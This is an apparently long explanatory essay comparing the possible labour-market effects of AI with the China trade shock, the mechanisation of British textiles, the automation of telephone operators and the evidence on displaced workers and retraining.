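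The number of jobs in the town had recovered, but its population had grown faster, and the share of working-age people in work was still about one percentage point lower than it would otherwise have been. The new jobs were mostly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and about two-thirds of the overall job growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

New workers took most of the jobs created in the recovery. Many had been children in 2000, and others were immigrants in their first American job. Women, graduates and US-born Hispanic workers were overrepresented among them. Autor and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that former factory workers helped fund the recovery by staying in town as they aged, because their federal pensions and health insurance brought in outside money and the town needed more nurses and care staff.

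Most factory workers in exposed zones stayed there. They became less likely than similar workers elsewhere to take a job in another zone, the opposite of what economists had expected. Most remained in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly. Their employment rate was about a percentage point lower by 2010 and had nearly caught up by 2019, but their earnings had not. As in Detroit, Black workers were disproportionately affected. They held 9 per cent of factory jobs in 2000, compared with 69 per cent for white workers, yet Black workers without degrees account for nearly as much of the net job loss as white workers without degrees.

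Factory employment shrank mainly because plants stopped hiring young people. According to Autor and colleagues, this accounts for 56 per cent of the decline between 2000 and 2019, so counting only layoffs would have missed more than half of the decline.

### Why economists had expected faster adjustment

Imports from poor countries were still small in the early 1990s, and the trade models of the time assumed that workers would move between industries and regions until the harm was spread thinly. Economists knew that some people would lose out, but they expected these to be less-educated workers across the country, whose pay would fall behind. Adam Ozimek, chief economist of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, recalled this consensus in *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026), an episode of the podcast The New Bazaar. He said that Krugman had expected trade to widen inequality,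 and that he himself had not foreseen the regional damage or the number of people who would stop working altogether.

Earlier studies had offered clues, but the models mostly left out their findings. Jacobson and colleagues had shown in 1993 that people who lose their jobs in mass layoffs tend to earn permanently less, and Bound and Holzer reported in 2000 that less-educated workers rarely leave a place when its economy weakens.

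Economists underestimated the China shock and may now be overcorrecting. Ozimek thinks many of them concluded from it that workers cope badly with any shock, when the evidence is about particular workers in particular places.

### Autor's case against a repeat

Autor explained his doubts about a repeat more fully to Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, in the interview *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*.

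He argues first that Chinese competition hit communities that made furniture, textiles, clothing, plastic dolls and simple electronics, whereas AI will affect offices nearly everywhere. He points out that the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, but nobody talks about a clerical shock because "there is no clerical capital of America to see it disappear."

Chinese import competition also wiped out entire industries at once, while Autor expects AI to change tasks within industries that survive. When a furniture plant closes, its accountant and its lorry drivers lose their jobs too. A company that automates its invoices still needs most of its other staff, and may find another role for the invoice clerk. That gives workers some protection, but not much to those whose whole job is one task, such as switchboard operators, who were no longer needed even though the telephone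 industry thrived.

His remaining point is that AI, unlike Chinese competition, will make many firms more productive, so they will welcome it. That should make companies healthier and increase growth, but it has drawbacks as well as benefits for workers. A furniture maker facing ruin from imports wanted the same protection as its employees did, whereas an employer that profits by replacing staff with AI does not.

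Autor does see one similarity with the China shock, which is that AI is a big change that could come quickly.

### Who and where AI would hit

The most detailed comparison of the two shocks is the Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock*, which Ozimek, Jason Harrison and Nathan Goldschlag published in June 2026. They argue that the China shock did lasting harm because it hit less-educated people who were clustered in less-educated places, and that AI threatens nearly the opposite group.

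For the China shock, they measured how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007 relative to each industry's output. 82 per cent of American workers, including everyone outside manufacturing, were in industries with no growth, and another 14 per cent were in industries where imports grew by less than 15 percentage points. About 5 per cent, or 6 million people, were in industries where imports grew by 15 points or more. The increase was 15 points in tyres, 54 in computers and 77 in footwear.

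There are no import statistics for AI, so they used ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who asked human experts and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes. The share of workers who count as highly exposed is less than 1 per cent if this must be true of 90 per cent of their tasks, and 27 per cent if half is enough. Ozimek agreed on the podcast that such measures are guesswork. AI has also improved a great deal since the ratings were made, so 27 per cent may now be too low.

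Under each definition of AI exposure, the exposed workers have much more schooling than those of the China shock. About 60 per cent of the most China-exposed workers had no schooling beyond high school, and 6 per cent had an advanced degree. In the broad AI group, only 17 per cent stopped at high school and 18 per cent have an advanced degree. The gap remains when each group is compared with the workforce of its own time, so the general rise in Americans' schooling since 1991 does not explain it. The China-exposed workers were 10.4 percentage points more likely than the workforce of their time to have stopped at high school, while the AI-exposed groups are 13.7 to 24.1 points less likely than today's workforce.

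The workers exposed to AI also earn more. About a third of the China-exposed workers were in the best-paid third of earners, as would be expected in a group chosen at random. The share is 43 per cent for the broad AI group and nearly two-thirds for the narrowest.

The geographical difference is even greater. The ten commuting zones most exposed to the China shock had, on average, 5.8 times the exposure of an average zone. The ten most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average exposure, and they have more graduates than most zones. On exposure, at least, this counts against Chakravorti's forecast of a "wired belt".

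### Small differences between towns can hide a large shock

Those ratios measure how unevenly a shock falls, and an evenly spread shock can still be large. If the average zone resembles the country as a whole, a little under 5 per cent of its workers were highly exposed to Chinese imports. In the ten worst-hit zones, the share was 5.8 times that, or about 27 per cent.

On the broad definition of AI exposure, 27 per cent of workers in the average American zone are exposed, as large a share as was exposed to Chinese competition in the ten hardest-hit zones. On the narrow definition, the share is under 1 per cent, and the effect would be noticeable in hardly any town.

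The outcome therefore depends on how many exposed workers lose their jobs, and nobody knows that for AI. The Economic Innovation Group cites estimates that the China shock eliminated 1 to 2 million jobs, equal to between a sixth and a third of the 6 million workers highly exposed to it, although some of those losses were in other industries. If AI displaced the same fraction of the broad group, between 4.5 and 9 per cent of all American workers would lose their jobs.

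Displacing even 9 per cent of the workforce over sixteen years, the length of the China period in this analysis, would mean less than 0.6 per cent a year. Over two years it would mean 4.5 per cent a year, a pace Americans have experienced only in severe recessions. Speed therefore matters a great deal, and there is no particular reason to expect AI to displace workers at the same rate as Chinese imports did.

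Ozimek and his co-authors raise this objection themselves, granting that replacing someone who works on a laptop could be as simple as installing an AI agent, and that most of the exposed 27 per cent could lose their jobs in quick succession. They think this unlikely because AI on that scale needs data centres, which take time to build and already face political opposition, while prices for computing equipment are rising at the fastest pace since 1959. They add that such job losses would come with rapid economic growth, which would create demand for other workers.

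The shortage of hardware is a good reason to expect a slower shock, but it does not limit how large the shock eventually becomes. The argument about growth is weaker, because it assumes that people will do much of the extra work that growth creates. They concede that a shock large enough to upend the labour market overnight would make comparisons with the China shock "pointless". Their optimism is therefore about a moderate AI shock, and is not evidence that the shock will be moderate.

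### Does education protect people from AI?

Ozimek and his co-authors have good evidence that better-paid and better-educated workers fared better in earlier economic shocks. Over sixteen years, low-wage workers in the industries most exposed to Chinese competition lost the equivalent of 1.2 years of their initial earnings compared with similar workers in other industries, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. Educated workers also recovered faster from the Great Recession and the decline of coal mining. For more than 80 years, the unemployment rate among the least-educated third of American workers has usually been at least double the rate among the most-educated third.

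Cardiff Garcia, who hosts the podcast, objected that educated workers may have adapted to earlier shocks because those shocks mainly hit other workers. Ozimek replied that educated workers have better second, third and fourth choices, and can take a slightly worse job when someone at the bottom of the job market would have none.

That is probably true of most shocks, but Garcia's point still holds. When a shoe factory closed, its accountant could take the same skills to a hospital or a bank. If AI does the accounts at all three, the hospital and the bank will also need fewer accountants.

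The places that did well have a similar weakness as evidence. Ozimek mentions Raleigh and San Jose, which prospered despite being among the zones most exposed to Chinese competition. Autor and colleagues left San Jose's zone out of their 2025 analysis because its growth in well-paid work outside manufacturing was so unusual. San Jose survived the loss of factory work by expanding office work, which is now at risk from AI, and Frey worries about the city's knowledge workers.

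The record of earlier technologies may be a closer guide. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, describes his research with Kogan, Schmidt and Seegmiller on individual Americans' earnings between 1980 and 2010. They compared the text of patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation to see when new technology came close to what a particular worker did. They classed technology related to routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as instructions, as mainly labour-saving, and technology related to other tasks as mainly labour-augmenting, meaning that it made workers more productive.

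Labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of workers who were already in an occupation when it arrived. These losses occurred in both services and manufacturing, in both cognitive and manual jobs, and among both graduates and non-graduates. The losses from Chinese imports followed quite a different pattern.

Labour-augmenting technology increased employment in the affected occupations and raised new entrants' earnings, but slightly reduced incumbents' average earnings. The losses were largest among older workers and those who earned more than others in the same occupation and industry. Papanikolaou and his colleagues suspect that these workers' high pay had come from specific skills that the new technology made less valuable. More than half of the average loss came from people who changed employers and took a large pay cut, often after leaving their old job involuntarily.

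These findings are compatible with the evidence on trade, because a veteran machine operator could earn more than their colleagues without being among the best-paid third of the country. The data also stop in 2010, when machines could not fully perform the non-routine tasks that AI increasingly can. But the findings show that technology has hurt educated workers in the past, so those workers' resilience to Chinese imports is weak evidence that they will be resilient to AI. Growing demand for an occupation would not necessarily protect the people already in it, either.

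### Is a dispersed shock milder, or only harder to see?

Towns probably suffer less when job losses are scattered across the country. The same number of losses in one place does much more damage to local shops and restaurants, and can turn into a slump in the whole local economy. The Economic Innovation Group notes that Americans lose about 30 million jobs a year to layoffs and business closures even outside recessions, and that a few million more, spread evenly over place and time, would have been a small addition.

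Ordinary turnover is an imperfect comparison, though. A bookkeeper whose employer goes bankrupt in a normal year can apply to other firms that need bookkeepers. If AI has taken over bookkeeping, each town will lose relatively few jobs, but firms everywhere will be cutting bookkeepers at the same time, so moving to another city will not help.

It is therefore much less clear whether dispersal makes the loss milder for the displaced person. The earnings records that Papanikolaou describes show that technology has harmed individuals in many kinds of work. Autor's remark about clerical workers shows that the country can lose millions of jobs without much notice, but it does not cover how the clerks fared afterwards.

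Economists could miss such a loss too. They found the China shock by comparing heavily exposed zones with lightly exposed ones, a method that cannot detect a loss all zones share. If the ten zones most exposed to AI are only 1.2 times as exposed as the average, such a comparison might find little difference even if every zone were losing jobs. Researchers would have to follow individual workers or occupations instead.

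The factory towns got little help despite being visible. The federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to trade paid out far less than disability insurance, and national policy had few ways to help a single town.

### What monetary policy could do

A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country. In the mid-2000s a lower rate might have supported spending in a furniture town, but it would also have stimulated every city that was already doing well, including some with a housing bubble. Monetary policy can more easily address job losses across the whole country, because the places that need lower rates are no longer a small minority. The Economic Innovation Group therefore expects it to be more powerful against a large AI shock than it was against the China shock. On The New Bazaar, Ozimek said the same of government spending and tax cuts, and added that rapid growth would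 give the government more money.

Lower interest rates can make up for a shortage of spending. If laid-off office workers stop eating out, cheaper borrowing can encourage other people to spend and keep the restaurants open. But lower rates cannot make employers hire people for a skill that AI supplies for less. If firms meet the extra demand by buying more AI, output recovers but the office workers stay unemployed.

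Ozimek allows for this possibility. If demand for labour stayed weak after the economy had recovered, he would use a wage subsidy, in which the government pays part of a worker's wage to make hiring cheaper. This can raise employment as long as there is enough work that people still do almost as cheaply as machines. As the machines' costs fall, the government must pay a larger share of each wage for the same effect.

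## Which skills did earlier machines replace?

Chinese imports closed whole plants, but a machine usually takes over particular tasks. What happens to workers then depends a good deal on which tasks they have left. The earliest large cases were in the British textile industry, where machines took over spinning from about 1770 and began to take over weaving about forty years later.

### Hand spinners and hand-loom weavers

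Spinners twist wool, cotton or flax into yarn, and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. According to the historian Ben Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, some 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 per cent of the population, spun by hand in about 1770. Nearly all were women and the rest were children. Many spun when the farms had no work for them. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) cites estimates that machines cut this to 2,000 hours by 1780 and 300 by about 1795. Cotton spinners lost their work first, then spinners of wool and flax, and by the 1830s factories had taken over the whole trade.

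Nobody counted the unemployed at the time, so Schneider compares what travellers and parish officials wrote about women's work. Around 1770 such work was widely available. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief surveyed parishes, and 34 per cent of the 1,563 that replied reported little or irregular work for women, while 14 per cent reported none. Textile factories had not hired the spinners. Even in 1851 these factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of their workers were men and boys. Farming and the size of the population also changed between 1770 and 1834, so machines may not explain all of the scarcity, but a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

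Historians disagree about how well spinning paid before it was mechanized. Allen, an economic historian, argues that British spinners' high wages made it worth inventing machines to replace them. Humphries and Schneider compiled a long series of spinners' wages that contradicts his account.

Weavers prospered at first, because cheap yarn meant far more cloth to weave. Acemoglu and Johnson report one estimate that weavers earned 40 shillings for a four-day week between 1780 and 1800. The work was easy to learn and people could do it at home, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners. Britain had 108,000 hand-loom cotton weavers in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820. Even if all the weavers in 1820 had once been spinners, they would have made up only about a third of Schneider's 700,000.

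Hand-loom weavers' weekly pay fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to about 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830, while cotton factory workers earned about 10 shillings in both 1806 and 1820. Yet the number of hand-loom weavers did not fall. Britain had about 250,000 of them in 1834, when it also had at least 100,000 power looms. Some weavers valued their independence too much to enter a factory, but they also had few alternatives, since power-loom weaving employed only 11,000 people in 1820.

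MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) attributes the collapse in pay to the power loom, but the loom can only be part of the explanation. If the 40-shilling estimate is roughly right, weavers' pay had already halved by 1806, when people still wove almost all cotton cloth by hand. Even in 1813, the country had only 2,400 power looms. Overcrowding in the trade probably caused much of the early decline, because almost anyone could learn to weave and weavers had little protection from newcomers. The power loom then made their situation much worse.

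### Engels' pause

Pay lagged behind productivity outside weaving too. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) argued that in the first half of the nineteenth century British real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated while output per worker grew and the rate of profit doubled. Pay rose in line with productivity only after the middle of the century. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause?* (2019) quotes Allen's figures for 1780 to 1840, when output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. If AI caused a similar pause, most people could keep their jobs and still miss out on the gains for a whole working life.

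The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) disputes that the episode is a useful guide to AI. Wages grew slowly during the pause, but no more slowly than in the half-century before it. Productivity also grew slowly, because steam power took so long to spread. In 1830 all the steam engines in Britain produced about as much power as 1,000 modern cars. The magazine blames workers' hardship mostly on expensive food, which it traces to war and high tariffs on imported grain.

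The main evidence on this side comes from the historian Nicholas Crafts. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), he agrees that workers' living standards rose more slowly than output per worker, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because the price of what workers make can fall relative to the price of what they buy.

Suppose a mill worker makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for a shilling (12 pence) each, and earns 6 of the 10 shillings. A better machine raises her output to 15 yards, but the price falls to 8 pence a yard, so the cloth still brings in 10 shillings and she still earns 6. She makes 50% more cloth but can buy no more bread, and her employer's share has not grown either. People who buy cloth get the whole gain. Allen, however, finds that profits took a larger share of national income at the expense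 of labour and land.

The Economist also argues that no technology has ever spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long. Schneider's spinners look like an exception. The magazine points out that unemployment was generally modest and that the mix of British occupations changed little before the 1850s, but such statistics probably miss many women who spun at home between other jobs.

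Sarah O'Connor, in the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, thinks both sides are relying on the wrong evidence. The figures are patchy, and she doubts that wages would behave the same way today, because Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state. National averages also hide who gained and who lost. She is right to distrust the averages. Acemoglu and Johnson compare estimates of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833 ranging from 8 to 40 per cent, depending on whose wages and prices one uses. That range is too wide to support a forecast about AI in either direction. The evidence that hand-loom weavers became much poorer is far stronger.

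### Machines replaced mental work before AI

Spinning machines replaced dexterity more than strength, so Wolfers oversimplifies by saying that earlier machines replaced physical work whereas AI replaces thinking. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an early historian of the cotton trade who called the water-frame, a factory spinning machine, "a substitute for human skill".

Machines took over mental work in offices throughout the twentieth century. People with the job title "computer" once did long calculations by hand, in places such as observatories and aircraft laboratories, until electronic computers took over the work. Word processors and accounting software later took over much of the work of typists and bookkeepers.

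However, those machines could do only some kinds of mental work. In 2003 Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane drew the distinction between routine (programmable) and non-routine tasks that Papanikolaou and his colleagues later used. Mental and physical work each include both kinds. Adding up a ledger and welding the same joint on every car body are routine, while writing a persuasive letter and cleaning a cluttered hotel room are non-routine, however dull the cleaning may be.

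*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares official descriptions of American jobs from 1977 and 2018. Routine tasks fell from 50 to 32 per cent of all the tasks listed. They made up two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared and only a sixth of the new ones.

The change is smaller when each job is weighted by the number of people who did it. With this weighting, the routine share of tasks fell from 42 to 36 per cent. Routine tasks made up 46 per cent of the tasks that disappeared, only slightly more than their original share. The shift came largely from new tasks, which were overwhelmingly non-routine.

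The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks suited computers that followed written instructions. People can do many things they cannot fully explain, such as recognising a face or noticing that a letter sounds rude, and programmers could not write adequate rules for these. AI systems learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules. Autor and Thompson, for instance, had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks into routine and non-routine, which takes judgement and so would have counted as non-routine work in 2003. When they checked 100 of its answers, they agreed with 89.

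### Why two kinds of clerk fared so differently

The amount of routine work in a job is a poor guide to how automation will affect its pay. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost many routine tasks to computers after 1980, with almost opposite results. The table gives Autor and Thompson's estimates, with pay adjusted for inflation.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
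| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change | −32% | +175% |
| Hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change | +39% | −13% |

In 1980 the inventory clerks earned more. By 2018 the accounting clerks earned 46 per cent more than they did.

Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them with problems and decisions that require training. Computers also took over the harder parts of inventory clerks' jobs, such as computing prices and compiling inventories. These clerks were left mostly with counting, weighing and stocking shelves, which almost anyone can do.

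Autor and Thompson explain the difference with a model in which workers must be able to do all of a job's tasks except those done by machines. Suppose skill runs from 1 to 10, people can do any task at or below their own level, and a job combines tasks at levels 2, 5 and 8, so only people at level 8 or above can take it. If a machine takes over the level-8 task, everyone at level 5 or above qualifies, more people enter and pay falls. If the machine takes over the two easier tasks instead, workers spend all their time on level-8 work. They produce more, and people with less skill still cannot compete with them, so pay rises.

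Autor and Thompson also predict that removing a job's easy tasks leaves fewer people able to enter it and reduces employment. This is harder to see from their model, because anyone who could do the level-8 task before can still do it. The theory depends on a job's hardest remaining task, while their data measure the average difficulty of its tasks. The prediction could still hold in a real office, where junior clerks may once have started with the easy work and learned the rest on the job. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that accounting clerks may have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them. The number of inventory clerks may likewise have grown partly because there was more stock to handle.

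Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, because two are too few to settle it. They judged how much expertise a task needs by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. "Luminance", for instance, is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". The method misjudges some kinds of work, rating many executives' tasks as simple because their descriptions use vague phrases such as "prepare plans".

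Between 1980 and 2018, an increase of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required went with an 18 per cent rise in pay relative to other jobs. An increase a tenth as large went with about 5 per cent lower employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Jobs that gained tasks tended to gain both workers and pay. These are averages, and individual jobs varied widely around them. Changes in expertise explain only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth that the other factors leave unexplained.

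To get closer to cause and effect, they calculated how each job's average expertise would have changed if the job had lost all its 1977 routine tasks. Pay fell in jobs with a predicted loss of expertise and rose in those with a predicted gain. Employment moved clearly in the predicted direction only after they left out four occupations where it had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They also had to exclude typists, because every task in the typist's job description was routine and removing those tasks left nothing to measure.

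Those exclusions matter for AI because the model assumes that every job includes some tasks machines cannot do. Inventory clerks' pay fell, but they still had shelves to stock. When a machine can do nearly everything in a job, lower skill requirements do not bring in new workers, because there is hardly any work left for them to do.

Early evidence on AI nevertheless fits the model where people still do part of the work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes research by Klein Teeselink and Carey on job postings in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks. The paper also describes an experiment in which Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to some of 453 marketers and grant writers. Those with access wrote faster and better, and the weaker writers among them improved most.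 This helps weaker writers in the short run, but it also makes good writing less scarce, which could eventually reduce the best writers' pay.

### What earlier machines left for people to do

Earlier machines could each do only a narrow range of things. A spinning mule could not weave, for example, and accounting software could not calm an angry customer. The machines left many human skills untouched, and the jobs that used those skills eventually employed displaced workers or, in many cases, their children.

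According to Autor and Thompson's figures, production jobs fell from about 17 to 9 per cent of US employment between 1980 and 2018, and clerical jobs from 16 to 13 per cent. Professional and managerial jobs grew from 29 to 39 per cent, while cleaning, protective, health-support and personal service jobs grew from 9 to 14 per cent. Most of the growth was therefore in professional and managerial jobs, which consist largely of analysis, writing and decisions.

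New kinds of work also helped. In the MIT Stone Center paper *What makes new work different from more work?*, Autor and three colleagues find that new work pays a premium because few people have the expertise it needs. That premium depends on people learning the new skill before machines do. Software used to arrive years after a job had become routine, but an AI system that can learn from examples might take on a new kind of office work almost as soon as people invent it.

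Workers who lose their jobs to one machine can also move into work that a later machine takes over, as happened to spinners who took up weaving. The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery in those years, probably because of what was happening to the weavers. In 1817 he wrote that no new machine entirely replaces human labour. By 1821 he had added a chapter on machinery to his main work, and he wrote in a letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all the work that people do.

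### How much work AI leaves

In 2013 Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at risk of automation within two decades. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) lists the three barriers they expected to protect other jobs: complex perception or manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence.

As of late 2026, only physical manipulation still looks like a strong barrier to automation. AI systems write, design, program, prove theorems, interpret images and hold long conversations. They still make mistakes, and people may do some of these things better, but they already cover much of the work that people moved into after 1980.

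Physical work has resisted automation because movements and perceptions that come easily to people are often very hard for machines, a problem roboticists call Moravec's paradox. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies this idea to American jobs, considering among other things how much data exists for a machine to learn from and how much the work depends on know-how that people cannot put into words. Autor and Thompson describe tasks such as packing light boxes as still at the frontier of automation, although almost any adult can do them without training.

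According to Autor and Thompson's figures, production, construction, transport, farming, mining and service jobs made up about 38 per cent of American employment in 2018. The other 62 per cent were professional, managerial, technical, clerical and sales jobs. Many of these, such as teaching, firefighting and shop work, also require someone to be present. But if even half of them are done mainly at a screen, AI can do work in about 31 per cent of all jobs, nearly twice the share that were clerical in 1980.

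The physical parts of in-person work such as nursing and childcare help protect it from automation, and some patients and parents will want a human even where a machine could do the job. Service jobs have grown since 1980, so this kind of work can expand while computers take over other tasks. But we can't infer from that growth how strongly people would prefer a human to a capable and much cheaper machine, because until recently they didn't have that choice.

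Work can also remain with people because somebody has to be accountable for it. A company may want a named accountant to approve its books, and a hospital may want a doctor to answer for a diagnosis, even if AI does most of the analysis. This protection comes from law and custom, so governments and employers can remove it. It may not preserve many jobs, since one accountant could approve work that ten used to do.

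Physical jobs might survive but pay less. If large numbers of office workers had to look for manual work, they could learn in a day to pack boxes, and packers would face the same crowding that hand-loom weavers did. Electricians would have more protection, at least for the years it takes to train new ones.

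## How easily did displaced workers move into other work?

An office worker who loses her job and takes one packing boxes no longer counts as unemployed, but she may earn less for the rest of her career. Economists measure such losses by comparing the later earnings of people who lost their jobs in plant closures and mass layoffs with those of similar people who kept theirs. They prefer these cases to individual dismissals because an employer that closes a whole plant is not singling out its weakest workers, whose pay might have fallen anyway.

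### What a layoff costs

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's study of workers in Pennsylvania, which trade models had mostly left out, was of this kind. Manning and Aguirre (2026) review it alongside later work in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* and report that earnings can stay lower for more than a decade and incomes can remain unstable for 15 to 20 years. Kletzer and Fairlie, whom they cite, found that displaced young men earned 18 per cent less at first and still 9 per cent less after five years. For older workers, the lasting loss was 10 to 18 per cent.

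Much depends on which other jobs are available. Jacobson and his co-authors found larger losses in regions where employment was growing slowly. Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved into more skilled occupations caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved into less skilled ones never did. (Some of that gap may reflect the people rather than the jobs, since abler workers are more likely to move up.)

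Studies disagree on whether education protects displaced workers. Braga found that graduates' wages fell by 20 per cent after displacement and high-school dropouts' by only 3 per cent, apparently because graduates had more training that was useful only to their old employer. Athey and colleagues found the opposite in Sweden. A degree does not reliably protect someone who has already lost a job, though the Economic Innovation Group may still be right that educated workers as a group cope better with shocks.

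Most of these studies combine people who lost their jobs for many reasons. In general, older workers suffer more from layoffs. Couch and Placzek put older workers' earnings losses at more than twice those of younger workers, and Farber found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. But Kogan and others, whose research Papanikolaou describes, isolated technology as a cause and found that losses from labour-saving technology had no systematic relation to age. If the same is true of AI, being young will protect workers less than the general research on layoffs suggests.

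### The telephone operators

Few machines have replaced a large occupation as completely as the telephone dial, or on such well-recorded dates. In 1920 about 4 per cent of the nearly 3 million young, white, American-born women in paid work were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, did not hire Black operators until after 1940. Former operators remembered the job as better paid and more interesting than factory work, but exhausting. Turnover at AT&T was up to 40 per cent a year, according to its internal memos.

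Mechanical switching let callers connect themselves by turning a dial. Inventors had built such a system by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not begin recommending it to its regional companies until 1917 and did not finish converting its network until 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the many other AT&T activities that had come to be organized around the operators. The equipment was also profitable only in larger markets.

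The change was therefore slow across the country but abrupt in each city. After two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment within minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing to measure what happened to the women. They dated the conversions using AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They focused on about 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which converted before the 1940 census.

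Following individual operators was harder, because most women changed their surnames when they married, which made them difficult to find in the next census. To trace them, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had posted on the website FamilySearch. They followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later, along with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods. They could then check whether operators fell further behind these neighbours in cities that had converted than in cities that had not.

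Operators in those cities were 8 percentage points less likely than their neighbours to be in the same job ten years later, about a third below the rate at which they would otherwise have stayed. Most operators would have left within ten years anyway, which is why the effect seems small for a technology that removed most of the work.

Operators who were already over 25 suffered most. They were more likely to have made the job a career, and after a conversion they were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in any paid work ten years later. Among operators of all ages who were still working, those in converted cities were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less than those of operators elsewhere. The census did not record individual earnings until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross had to use the typical pay for each occupation, and the true loss of pay could be larger or smaller.

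Few displaced telephone operators found a similar job. They rarely moved to the private switchboards that some companies, hospitals and hotels had, or to other work at the telephone company. Some of the older women left town. A government survey published in 1933 followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some in other cities, and 33 had jobs with other employers, mostly in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less, even though the telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them work.

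### Why younger women still found jobs

After a conversion, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Because turnover was high, the lost jobs might have given a start in work to several times as many women as held them at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that almost 14 per cent of white, American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some point.

Yet they found no fall in the share of young women in work in the years after a conversion. The margin of error is wide, however, and even by a lenient statistical standard the data do not quite rule out a drop in employment as large as the number of jobs lost.

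Better evidence comes from the jobs that young women took instead. Operators' share of young women's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Some other shares had to rise, since the total is always 100 per cent, but if the women had spread across other occupations in proportion to the existing jobs, restaurant work would have gained less than 0.1 points and secretarial work less than 0.2. Employers in these two fields seem to have taken on women who would otherwise have become operators.

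The women in their early twenties often became secretaries, which paid about as much as operating a switchboard. The teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, which paid less.

Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that these women crowded into other trades and pushed wages down, the way the hand-loom weavers had, but their wage data cannot rule out a change of up to 10 per cent in either direction. The women did not push other groups out of secretarial or restaurant jobs either. Dial equipment created some work for technicians, but telephone companies gave nearly all of it to men.

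Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new work for young women who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The adjustment worked less well in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Depression, when few employers wanted extra staff.

The economy had a fairly small group to absorb, since operators held only a few per cent of young women's jobs, and office work was expanding rapidly. The share of American women working outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20 per cent in 1900 to nearly 50 per cent in 1950. A young woman who could not become an operator in 1930 could learn to type and look for office work. A young woman who cannot find work as a secretary today because of AI would need some other occupation to be growing in the same way.

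### What retraining achieved

Retraining has also worked best where employers were already hiring. Quartz's *Manufacturing's Collapse Offers a Grim Playbook for AI's White-Collar Disruption* describes evaluations of two American programmes, WorkAdvance and Project QUEST, which trained people for particular industries with vacancies. The programmes raised participants' earnings by 11 to 40 per cent. Project QUEST's health care trainees were still earning over $5,000 a year more nine years after they enrolled. The article attributes this success to training people for existing jobs, instead of retraining them broadly and hoping that employers would want them.

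*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on people whose old jobs were exposed to AI. It studied the main federal training programme between 2012 and 2023, matching participants in about 108,000 periods of training with similar people from similarly exposed occupations who had received only help with finding a job. Among workers from the more exposed half of occupations, those who trained earned about $1,470 more per quarter, or roughly 15 per cent of the $10,000 or so that participants had earned per quarter before training.

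Caseworkers decided who could train, rather than assigning people at random, and they may have chosen people who would have done better anyway. The sample also includes only people who had earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three after it. It can therefore show whether training led to better-paid work, but not whether training helped people find work at all or whether the gains lasted.

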